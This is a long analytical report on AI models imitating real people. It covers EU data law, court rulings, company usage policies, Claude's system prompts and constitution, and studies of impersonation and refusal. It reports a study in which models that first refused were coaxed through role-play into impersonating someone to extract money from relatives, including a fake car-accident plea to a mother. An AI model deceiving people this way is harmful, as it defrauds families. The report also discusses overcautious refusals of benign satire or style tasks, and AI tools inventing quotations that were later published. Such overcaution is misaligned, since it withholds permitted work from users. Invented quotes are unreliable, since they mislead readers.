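Regulators disagree about whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores none, so people can demand correction of its output but not of the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, later said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each one.

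Both noyb complaints were about answers that users could take as fact. Requested fiction is harder to call inaccurate. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about exam scripts, that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate's wrong answers are still an accurate record of what he knew at the time. Similarly, lines written to rehearse a pay conversation are not meant to record what the boss thinks, so they are hardly inaccurate for that purpose. They become inaccurate if the user records them as the boss's opinion.

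The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, which probably covers the son who asks about his father. It does not exempt the company whose assistant he uses. The father's dementia is health data, which companies may process only with explicit consent or under another exception. A strict reading would make it hard for an assistant to help anyone care for a sick parent, since the user has to mention the illness to get useful help. It would be odd for the law to block a careful third-person answer about the father as well as an imitation of him.

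Erasure works poorly for voicing because the model composes its words afresh each time. OpenAI can delete a chat in which "Schumacher" describes his coma, but the model can write a new one a minute later. The provider would have to block such requests in advance. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing an article that did not exist. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from writing anything true that named him or anyone else called Jonathan Turley. A rule against inventing first-person statements about a named person's health would be much narrower.

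A guardian can make these requests for an incapacitated person. That gives the retired headteacher with dementia a better chance than American defamation law does, because if someone notices the invented praise for the care home, her guardian could object to it even though it flatters her.

### Russmedia and platforms for imitations

In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for platforms to blame their users. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

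The court held that Russmedia and the person who posted the advertisement were joint controllers of the data in it. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to reuse them. The court required such a marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life, before they appear. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. It must also take measures against copying. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosts.

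A private chat with an assistant is quite different from a marketplace, because nobody else sees the result. The ruling is a closer match for Character.AI, where users build imitations of real people and offer them to others. If the same duties applied there, the platform would have to notice a Schumacher bot that discusses his brain injury before anyone could use it, and ask for his consent. Removing it after a complaint, as Character.AI did with the bot of Jennifer Crecente, would be too late. (She was dead, so the GDPR itself would not have protected her.)

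The court was ruling on advertisements, and how far its reasoning extends is uncertain. Checking every post or bot in advance would be expensive, and a platform that has to establish who its users are can hardly let them stay anonymous. A cautious company might ban all imitations of living people, including satire of politicians, whose opinions also count as sensitive data. The Künast case concerns a social network, but the EU court's answers will probably affect platforms that host chatbots too.

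## What AI companies' rules now say

AI companies regulate imitation of real people in two ways. Their usage policies list what customers may not do with the models, and customers who ignore these policies can lose their accounts. The companies also instruct the models on how to respond to such requests, which affects whether customers get the text.

Most usage policies now let users write as a real person, with or without that person's consent, as long as nobody mistakes the words for the person's own. Anthropic's instructions to its assistant Claude are stricter about public figures but have no rule on imitating private people. None of the rules compared below mentions people who have lost the capacity to consent.

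### The usage policies compared

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Users may not impersonate real individuals to "falsely attribute content" or to mislead an audience about its source, but they may write "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. They forbid using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", and separately forbid impersonation and defamation.

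Character.AI puts more weight on permission. Its rules, as ConductAtlas quotes them, ban impersonating anyone, famous or not. They also ban using a person's name, likeness or persona without permission or outside "permissible contexts".

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars impersonating a person, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. After the discovery of the celebrity chatbots, Meta told Reuters in August 2025 that it prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted characters labelled as parodies. Meta also publishes models that anyone can download and run. Its April 2025 licence terms for one of them, Llama 4, bar impersonating another individual without consent, authorisation or legal right. In its January 2025 policy, Elon Musk's company xAI largely referred users to the law, including people's privacy and right of publicity.

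| Rules and date | What triggers them | Do they cover text? | Satire and fiction | Private or incapacitated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Deception about who is speaking | Yes | Allowed if clearly disclosed | All "real individuals"; incapacity not mentioned |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Missing consent plus possible confusion; impersonation; defamation | Yes, except perhaps the likeness rule | No exception stated | Everyone; incapacity not mentioned |
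| Google, December 2024 | Deception without disclosure | Yes | Google may make exceptions for artistic and educational work | Everyone, including the dead; incapacity not mentioned |
| Meta's chatbots, August 2025 | "Direct impersonation" | Yes | Accepted if labelled as parody | Meta's statement concerned celebrities |
| Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | Deception and missing consent | Yes | No exception stated | Everyone; incapacity not mentioned |
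| xAI, January 2025 | Breach of privacy or publicity law | Where the law does | Left to the law | Everyone; incapacity not mentioned |
| Character.AI, undated | Missing permission | Yes | Only "permissible contexts" | Names private individuals; incapacity not mentioned |

The word "likeness" makes OpenAI's first rule hard to apply to text. OpenAI gives photorealistic images and voices as examples, and in publicity law the word usually refers to someone's appearance. An invented interview fits better under the ban on impersonation. That ban has no written exception for satire, but it appears in a list of ways to "manipulate or deceive people", so a monologue that every reader recognises as a joke probably doesn't break it, though that depends on how OpenAI interprets the rule. OpenAI also bars political campaigning with its services, so it forbids such a monologue if it is for an election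 campaign.

The Llama licence is the hardest of these to enforce because people can run Llama on their own computers, where Meta cannot see what they write and has no account to close. Anthropic can warn users who break its rules, limit their access or close their accounts.

### How consent lost ground

OpenAI restricted imitation before ChatGPT existed. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet or Instagram post generators, according to a changelog it still publishes. The changelog gives no reason for the restriction.

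OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) date from 15 February, two months before Die Aktuelle printed its Schumacher interview. They required products that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots that depicted historical public figures were exempt. The rule applied to products, so it did not affect someone who used ChatGPT to rehearse a conversation about pay.

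OpenAI's earlier rule did not require consent, because a company could always add a label instead. If a living novelist objected to a chatbot that spoke as her, the developer could write "simulated" above the chat window and keep offering the chatbot.

In January 2024 OpenAI replaced the rule with a ban on impersonating another person or organisation "without consent or legal right". The ban dropped the option of a label, so read literally it was stricter. However, OpenAI listed impersonation among examples of deceiving or misleading others, so an obvious parody was still defensible. A copy of OpenAI's October 2025 *Usage policies* kept by the software company Databricks already contains the present clause on likeness. OpenAI said it made that revision to have one set of policies for all its products, and its changelog does not discuss impersonation.

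The first and latest versions of OpenAI's rule are quite similar in structure. In 2023, developers broke the rule if they had neither consent nor a clear label. Today, users break it if they lack consent and people could be confused. OpenAI now considers the effect on the audience, which a label may or may not change. Small print under a realistic fake would not be enough if readers missed it, while an absurd sketch needs no label because nobody would believe it. The current test is better for satirists and readers but harder for users to apply, since they have to guess how strangers will react.

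Anthropic's policy has changed more. An older version also barred impersonation "without consent or legal right". The current clause doesn't mention consent, which changes the result in two kinds of cases.

Suppose a publisher uses Claude to write an openly fictional diary in which a living novelist describes her divorce, although she has asked the publisher not to. The current policy seems to allow this because the publisher discloses that the diary is fiction. She might well be able to stop it under German law, as the *Esra* case suggests. Now suppose a singer lets Claude answer fan mail in his name, and the fans think he is writing to them himself. The older wording arguably permitted this because he consented. The current wording forbids it because the fans are wrong about who is writing.

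Authorised ghostwriting is not a problem under either version. The person named has adopted the words as her own before anyone else reads them, so they are not falsely attributed to her.

Anthropic describes its overall policy as a balance between useful applications and possible harm, and gives no separate reason for the impersonation clause. The clause is in the section on disinformation, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking mainly about misled audiences. OpenAI is a little more explicit about the person imitated. It puts the rule on likeness under the heading "Respect privacy" and introduces it by saying that people "are entitled to privacy". It bans impersonation under a different heading, on the grounds that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives.

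### What the policies would permit

Die Aktuelle's interview would break both companies' policies, since the cover misled readers into thinking that Schumacher had spoken. The local newspaper's invented interview with the retired headteacher who has dementia would also break them, although she has no claim under American defamation law. Like the German decisions in Eppler and Böll, the companies' rules against false attribution don't require harm to reputation.

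The result changes if the newspaper prints a clear notice above the headteacher's interview saying who wrote it. The notice keeps readers from being misled, and a user could call the interview disclosed fiction. Anthropic also forbids using its products to humiliate people or to misuse their health data without permission, but these clauses may not apply. A gentle, flattering interview humiliates nobody, and the reporter may know nothing about the headteacher's health beyond what the whole town knows.

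Anthropic gives politicians extra protection through a separate rule against content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, including "fabricated statements" and endorsements. Much of this rule repeats the general one, but it also covers accounts and automated systems that pose as a campaign.

The son who asks an AI assistant what his father with dementia wants does not break the impersonation rules, because he knows that a machine is answering. Anthropic also forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people on the basis of age or disability, but its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, which are very different from a worried son asking a leading question.

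Anthropic has stricter requirements for what it calls high-risk recommendations, which include advice to start or stop a medical treatment. A qualified person must review the recommendation before anybody relies on it. Whoever receives the advice, or is the subject of a decision based on it, must be told that AI was involved. These requirements would probably apply if a hospital used Claude to build the kind of patient preference predictor that Earp and his co-authors propose. They would help because a doctor would have to examine the prediction critically. The hospital would also have to tell any guardian or relative it advised using the prediction that AI was involved, which matters because telling an unconscious patient achieves nothing.

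Anthropic's list of high-risk areas also includes housing matters such as rental applications, evictions and ending a tenancy. It does not mention moving someone into a care home, so a family's decision about where a parent should live can fall outside these safeguards, even though it may be harder to reverse than a refused rental application.

### Claude's instructions on public figures

A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, including older versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomes this but regrets that Anthropic doesn't publish those for two other products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

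Under a rule in Anthropic's system prompts, Claude is happy to write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". It also avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to such figures. The prompts have contained this rule since at least 2025, when it appeared in Anthropic's *System prompts*. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026, version of 1 September) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, version of 9 November) repeat it.

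The sentence is about creative writing, and the same prompts let Claude discuss "virtually any topic factually and objectively". The first half therefore does not stop Claude from summarising a president's career, although read literally it would. The second half covers texts not usually considered creative, such as an opinion column with an invented quotation, which is close to what the television commentator did to Heinrich Böll.

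Even on the narrower reading, the rule is much stricter than the usage policy. The policy allows a comedian to use Claude for a clearly labelled satire of a prime minister, but under the prompt Claude should avoid writing it. The prompt has no exception for labels or parody. It also covers the third person, so a short story in which the prime minister misses a train is as doubtful as a monologue in her voice. Both would be plainly acceptable under the American view, and German law would also give writers considerable freedom to produce them.

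Anthropic warns customers that its safeguards may block some outputs, and that a block does not necessarily mean they have broken the policy. So the company accepts in principle that the policy and the product can differ. It does not explain in the prompts why it draws this line where it does. The Fable 5.1 prompt has several paragraphs and two worked examples on copyright, covering song lyrics, book covers and cartoon characters, but only half a sentence on public figures.

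Possible reasons are that a fabricated statement by a famous person spreads quickly and embarrasses the company whose model generated it, that public figures are more likely than most people to sue, and that a model can identify a famous person from the name alone. These reasons reasonably support caution about realistic quotations, but they are much weaker for a story about a missed train.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that the prompts, and therefore this rule, do not apply to the Claude API, the service through which other companies build products on the model. A private user who wants a joke about a politician is subject to the rule, but a company that sells writing advice in the names of famous authors would not be unless it wrote a similar instruction itself. Otherwise, it would have to comply only with the usage policy and the law. Anyone who thinks that people should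 control commercial use of their names would want the rule to cover the company and not the private user.

### An instruction that points the other way

A second instruction to Opus 5 is hard to reconcile with the first. As a default stance, Anthropic tells the model to decline only if it sees a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm" in helping. A request does not meet that standard just because it is playful, hypothetical, edgy or uncomfortable. A satirical monologue in the voice of a head of government is playful and perhaps edgy, but it is hard to name a serious harm it would do if nobody could take it as real.

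Both instructions have been in the Opus 5 prompt since its first version of 24 July 2026. The 16 April prompt for an older model, Opus 4.7, had the rule on public figures but no instruction to decline only for serious harm. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that by 9 November the company had added that instruction and kept the rule. Anthropic had also merged the rule's two sentences into one, so it evidently kept the rule deliberately.

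There are at least three ways to read the combination:

- The specific rule is an exception to the general one, as a lawyer would normally assume, and Claude should turn the satire down.
- The general rule sets the limit for every refusal, so Claude should write the satire unless it sees a serious risk.
- "Avoids" means less than "declines". Claude would steer the user towards an invented politician or a third-person piece, and write the original request if he insists.

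The wording gives the third reading some support. Anthropic makes absolute bans explicit in the child safety rules, where it writes that Claude "NEVER" does certain things and "MUST" refuse others. But the prompt does not settle the matter, so two users who ask for the same satire could get different answers, neither clearly wrong. The Fable 5.1 prompt has less of a conflict because its section on refusals has no general instruction to decline only for serious harm.

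For political requests, the Opus 5 prompt also offers a partial substitute. If a user asks for persuasive writing in favour of a position, Claude should present the best case the position's defenders would make, and frame it as theirs. A student who wants to understand a minister's housing policy could get the minister's real arguments in the third person, which would serve the student better than an invented speech, though this would not help a user who wants to make people laugh.

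### Private people

None of these prompts has a rule about writing as a boss, a neighbour or a father. This lets an employee practise asking for a raise, which a broad ban would prevent. But it also means that the prompts protect public figures more than private people, who may never learn what somebody wrote in their name. American libel law gives private people more protection, partly because public figures can respond publicly.

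The rule on public figures covers some incapacitated people but not others. It covers Schumacher because he is famous, regardless of his injury. The headteacher is not a public figure, so Claude would have to recognise the problem from its general instructions. Under Opus 5's standard, it would need to find a specific risk of serious harm in an interview full of kind words. It might find one if the user mentioned complaints about the care home, but he has little reason to mention them.

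One instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt could help in the father's case, although Anthropic included it among rules about users' wellbeing. Claude should avoid making claims about "any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation". Anthropic does give a reason for this rule: Claude depends on what the user tells it and cannot verify it. Claude cannot verify a son's description of his father either. If it answers as the father and writes "I feel lonely at home", it makes a claim about the father's state of mind based on one relative's word. However, the prompt allows Claude to speculate about people's motives when a user specifically asks, and the son has asked.

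### Role-play and third parties in the Model Spec and the constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are longer, published documents about how each company's models should behave in general. Both address the objection that an assistant lies whenever it speaks as someone else.

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, role-play does not violate the model's duty of honesty if the user asked for it or the context makes it obvious, even if the model pretends to be human. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution reaches the same result by distinguishing sincere assertions, which Claude itself puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not Claude's own view. A line in a play and an argument in a practice debate are both performative. When Claude plays a landlord and says "I'm keeping your deposit", it has not lied to the tenant who requested the scene.

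This reasoning protects only the user. It doesn't protect a senator when someone asks for an invented confession in the senator's voice, or the voters who later read it, because they aren't part of the conversation. The constitution's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. Whether Claude should help a user deceive other people is a question about harm, which Claude has to weigh against the value of the work.

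The constitution's factors for this weighing include how likely and severe the harm is, whether Claude would cause it directly, and how vulnerable the people involved are. A man with advanced dementia is vulnerable, so this guidance gives an assistant a reason to treat the care-home question differently from the rehearsal with the boss. The constitution also mentions consent, but its example is a user who accepts a risk to himself. It doesn't explain what follows when the person at risk cannot be asked.

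OpenAI's Model Spec treats third parties mainly as a matter of privacy. The assistant must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. This rule fits invented words poorly. An imitation of Schumacher that describes his condition reveals nothing if the model made it all up, although readers may believe they have learned a secret. In the father's case, the son supplied the sensitive information himself. Neither document appears to contain a rule about speaking as a real person who has not agreed.

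Anthropic says in its constitution that it prefers judgment to detailed rules partly because people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It also argues that a model trained to follow a narrow rule where the rule serves no purpose may draw bad conclusions about what kind of assistant it is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even if this does the user no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

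An unexplained ban on creative writing about public figures looks like a rule of that kind. Anthropic could reply that the constitution also accepts firm rules where mistakes would do great harm or where a model's judgment may be unreliable. That description fits a realistic statement forged in a candidate's name the night before an election, but not a sketch in which the chancellor explains that he sold the railways because he hates trains.

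## What assistants do when asked

Researchers have measured how convincingly language models imitate particular people and, in separate studies, how often models decline harmful requests. The studies below show that models readily write some things their makers' rules forbid, and that imitations are often more convincing than accurate. None of them tests whether a model is more careful when the person imitated cannot consent.

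### Fooling friends

In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then had to say which it was. The researchers built imitations of 12 people, using private messages from those who had agreed to this.

The real people convinced their acquaintances of their identity only 70.5 per cent of the time, so text alone is a poor guide to who is writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked from a sample chat and a store of facts about the person, passed as the person in 25 per cent of its chats, and GPT-4o in 5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was fine-tuned on the person's own messages and given the same kind of memory, and it did best, passing in 44 per cent. The computing cost less than five dollars per model. Close friends and siblings were also fooled if they rarely texted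 the person, but questions about current events or the person's surroundings regularly exposed the models. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a player chats with two people at once. Both claim to be the same friend, and the player has ten minutes to pick the real one. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and may not ask personal questions unrelated to it. When all participants were human, players picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing.

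The researchers then built an imitation of their lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends did not know that a machine was involved. In ten rounds between the machine and another friend pretending to be him, they chose the machine seven times. In 20 rounds between the machine and the author himself, they chose the author 13 times. Random guessing would produce seven or more out of ten about one time in six, so the study doesn't establish that the machine imitates him better than his friends do. It also doesn't establish that he is more convincing than the machine.

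### Private people and famous people

Famous people seem easier to imitate. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the politicians, journalists and others who had appeared on it. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic than the real ones. They also judged that about half of ChatGPT's answers differed in content from what the person had said, so they were willing to believe answers quite unlike the real ones. The result and the model are both old, and the comparison favoured ChatGPT because the real guests were improvising on television.

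The difference may depend more on who is judging than on fame. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of messages to imitate one private volunteer and showed the same kinds of replies to two groups. Seven acquaintances ranked his real replies first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of him, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies. This is only a case study, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but it fits the British result, since most viewers of *Question Time* have never met the guests.

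Nearly all readers of a magazine interview with an athlete don't know him personally, so a mediocre imitation is enough to mislead them. The children of a father with dementia know him well and would notice a wrong turn of phrase, but they are less able to notice a wrong opinion on something he never discussed with them.

A third test used software to judge the results. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) selected 100 ordinary Amazon reviewers whose style varied little from one review to the next. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a new one in the same style about a different kind of product. An attempt counted as successful if a program that compares writing styles rated the new review as similar to the old ones as two texts by one author usually are.

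Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 per cent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 per cent. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. But Gemini had mostly copied the originals. About 700 of its sentences matched them exactly under each of two sets of instructions, one of which expressly forbade copying. By comparison, there were 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same human authors.

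| Study | Person imitated | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbold and colleagues | Guests on a British debate programme | 948 British adults | Invented answers rated more authentic than real ones |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 private people | 114 acquaintances | Best model passed in 44% of chats, real people in 71% |
| Guo and colleagues | One private person | 7 acquaintances and 5 strangers | Acquaintances preferred the real replies, strangers some imitations |
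| Wellyanto and colleagues | One of the researchers | 20 friends | Chosen over a friend in 7 of 10 rounds, over the author in 7 of 20 |
| Gupta and Ishihara | 100 Amazon reviewers | Software | Best model succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, largely by copying |

The low scores in the last study are compatible with the higher ones above it, because software can count function words and contractions that people overlook, and the models had only about 2,100 words by each author to learn from. The study is weak evidence about whether a reviewer's sister would be fooled. But it suggests that someone who pastes a few of a colleague's texts into a chatbot and asks for another will usually get the chatbot's own style with some borrowed phrases.

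### Sounding right and being wrong

An imitation can match a person's tone and still misstate their views. Guo and colleagues asked their volunteer whether he preferred big cities or the slower life of smaller ones. He chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The version fine-tuned on his messages replied that both had their appeal and asked "What about you?" Another version leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town, which he had not said. Across the study, fine-tuning mainly improved the style of casual chat, while looking up his old messages helped more with his opinions.

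The question about cities is much like asking a father whether he wants to leave his house. The volunteer could correct the machine, and the researchers had 72,652 messages to work from.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had small open models predict how real users would comment on a post, and found a similar split. For English users, fine-tuning brought the predictions closer to the real comments in both wording and meaning. For users writing in Luxembourgish, of which the models had presumably seen far less, it brought the wording closer but moved the meaning further away. Even in English, individual predictions could be far off. When one person complained about a meeting that could have been an email, a user replied that this was the story of his life. The fine-tuned model predicted he would reply, "You should be grateful you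 have a job."

The same study found that examples of a user's writing were more useful to a model than a description of the user. Someone rehearsing a request for a raise usually gives the assistant only a description of the boss. Pasting in the boss's old emails might make the imitation more realistic, but it would also share the boss's private messages with the assistant.

More data doesn't fully solve the problem. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies in which models received more than 500 survey answers from each participant and then predicted that person's answers to new questions. The predictions correlated only weakly with the real answers, at 0.20 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Supporters of patient preference predictors rely on a much more encouraging experiment with long interviews, in which models did about 85 per cent as well as the participants' own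 repeated answers. The two figures measure different things, but a family should not assume that a father's letters would produce the better result.

Friends in the Personal Imitation Game also noticed that the machine overused the author's emojis and catchphrases and let insults pass. One friend, who had called it incompetent, remarked that the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers had told the model to stay on topic, which may be why it didn't. Giving in too easily is the more harmful error for someone practising a hard conversation, since he may go into the real one expecting to win.

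### How often models refuse

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully or partly in 21 per cent of cases. The researchers sorted the prompts into 14 kinds of harm, including defamation, but did not give impersonation its own category.

The overall figure is weak evidence about defamation, because the sampling began with just ten prompts per category. Defamatory requests may also be harder for a model to detect than most. A request for a bomb is recognisable from its words, but a request for a damaging story about a named person looks like any other writing task unless the model has information showing that the story is false. That would put private people at particular risk, since a model cannot check a rumour about somebody's neighbour.

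All 200 prompts were meant to be harmful, so a model that refused everything would have looked perfectly safe, and the study cannot show how often the tested models refuse harmless requests such as satire or a rehearsal.

The study mainly examined how models refuse. Most models justified a refusal by saying the request was wrong, and seldom cited their rules or lack of ability. They softened refusals mainly by supplying or offering a safer alternative, and less often with sympathy. In the care-home case, the alternative is useful but the moral judgement is not, because a son told that it would be unethical to put words in his father's mouth may well feel accused when he had only phrased a reasonable question badly.

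Different products can also treat the same request differently. Gupta and Ishihara wanted to include Perplexity, an AI search service, in their comparison, but dropped it because it repeatedly refused the task for policy and legal reasons. The six models they kept were given the same reviewers, texts and purpose, and produced all 2,400 imitations. Either response is defensible, since imitating a stranger's style in a product review is fairly harmless but is also what a seller of fake reviews would want.

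Whether a model agrees to impersonate someone also depends on how the request is worded. Shi and colleagues tested whether models would pose as a particular person to get money from that person's relatives. Many refused when asked outright, but every model tested, including those with explicit safety measures, eventually took part in such a deception. In one published example, an imitation built on Claude told a mother that her child had been in a car accident and needed help with the medical bills. This breaks every usage policy compared in the previous section and is clearly not satire. The models are from 2024, so the result may not describe current ones. It does show that a model's refusal of a plainly worded request is weak evidence of what it will do during a role-play.

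### Scores for following the rules

Two projects have tried to measure directly how well models follow their makers' published principles. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned each principle into 20 test prompts and ran them on 16 models. It then used each company's own model to judge whether the answers from that company's models complied. Anthropic's models complied in about 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 and Google's in 64.

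These scores don't make a fair ranking, because each company was marked against a different document. Anthropic's was its 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. The judges were also sometimes too literal. Under OpenAI's principles, models were to give only generic advice in an emergency, and the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR.

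The researchers list well over 100 kinds of rule, but none is about impersonating real people. Some forbid the assistant to present itself as human or to claim opinions or emotions. Read as literally as the CPR rule, these would forbid an assistant to play the user's boss, although nobody in that conversation is deceived.

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover every text-related part of the Spec. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72 per cent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest reasoning model in the test, in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, using a note for each conversation on what compliance would mean.

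The two researchers warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are simple and trivial and serious lapses count equally. The test also has only 596 conversations for 225 separate points, or between two and three for each. Even if a few concern role-play, that is too few to measure how often a model speaks for a real person when it shouldn't. The Model Spec appears to have no rule about speaking as someone who has not agreed, so a model could score 100 per cent and still answer as the father every time.

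Neither project tests the strictest rule these companies have published on the subject, the line in Claude's system prompt about avoiding creative writing on real public figures. Researchers usually use the programming interface, as Li and colleagues did, and that prompt is absent there. The app may therefore refuse a comedian's request for a satirical monologue, and none of these studies would have recorded that refusal.

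### False words nobody asked for

Assistants also invent quotations for users who want real ones. If a journalist asks what a critic wrote about a film and the assistant makes up a sentence, it has spoken as the critic without being asked to. Rules about which requests to refuse can't prevent this, because the journalist's request was legitimate.

Such quotations have been published. In August 2024 a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, resigned after a journalist at a rival paper noticed that some of his quotations sounded odd. He had used AI to help write his articles, and it had invented remarks by the state's governor and several private citizens. In the same month the film company Lionsgate withdrew a trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's *Megalopolis* that quoted harsh reviews of his earlier films by famous critics. The critics had not written the quoted lines, which an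 AI tool had apparently supplied. In both cases the false quotations were plausible and rather dull, which helped them get past the editors.

These cases are two years old and do not show how common the problem is now. Estimating that would require knowing how many quotations people request from assistants and how many of the quotations they receive are real. The refusal studies do not cover this.

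The imitation studies suggest how an assistant can give a false impression of the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues told their model not to make up facts about the author, and by their reading of the chats it seldom did. But it once mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, for no apparent reason, and a friend who looked it up wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. In the money experiment, some models made false pleas for financial help without being told to.

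An assistant can also go wrong by copying a person's words with small changes. In the study of Amazon reviewers, one reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini kept the sentence but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". Such copying is merely unoriginal in a new review, but in a profile of the reviewer it would be a misquotation. The error would be hard to catch, because a fact-checker who searched for the phrase would find a nearly identical sentence by the same reviewer.

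### Private archives

Until recently, a user who wanted a convincing imitation of a private person had to collect that person's messages first. In August 2026, according to Wellyanto and colleagues, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected that the other people in those conversations get no notice and cannot opt out.

The researchers faced the same difficulty. Their author agreed to be imitated, but his archive contained messages from 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed. He removed names and sensitive conversations and later destroyed the data. An ordinary user has no ethics board to require these steps. If he connects his messages to an assistant, it can imitate his former girlfriend about as well as it can imitate him. The written rules on public figures do not protect her.

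### A test for people who cannot agree

None of these studies changes the state of the person's consent while keeping the rest of the request the same. A test could do this with small edits to one sentence. For the care-home request, the son might give any of the following reasons for asking the assistant instead of his father:

| What the son says about his father | What the version tests |
|---|---|
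| He is at work until six | Nobody has asked him, but the son could do so tonight |
| He is at sea and out of reach until Friday | He is absent but able to decide |
| He has told us never to speak for him | He has refused |
| He has advanced dementia | He cannot decide or object |

If a model answers as the father in all four versions, its response doesn't depend on consent. If it hesitates equally over the sailor and the man with dementia, its response depends on the father's absence and not on the more important difference, which is that the family can wait until Friday for the sailor.

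Researchers could then also vary whether the person is famous and whether the words stay in the chat or are made public, which makes 16 versions of each request. With 50 different requests, each state of consent would appear in 200 prompts, enough to detect a difference in refusal rates of roughly ten percentage points. The set should include requests an assistant ought to accept, such as a press quote that the director will check before release, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

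Besides counting refusals, graders should record whether the assistant wrote in the first person, whether it invented an illness or an opinion, and whether it asked what the father had said himself. People who have cared for a parent with dementia should grade some of the answers, because the CPR example shows that a software judge can apply a rule correctly without serving its purpose. The researchers would need to run each prompt several times, both in the consumer apps and through the programming interface, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

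The prompts should use invented people, because using a real man with a brain injury would mean generating hundreds of statements in his name without his consent. But a model cannot recognise an invented celebrity, so the test would not show how it responds to a famous name. A few public figures might agree to let their names be used in the versions where the person is merely busy or has said no.
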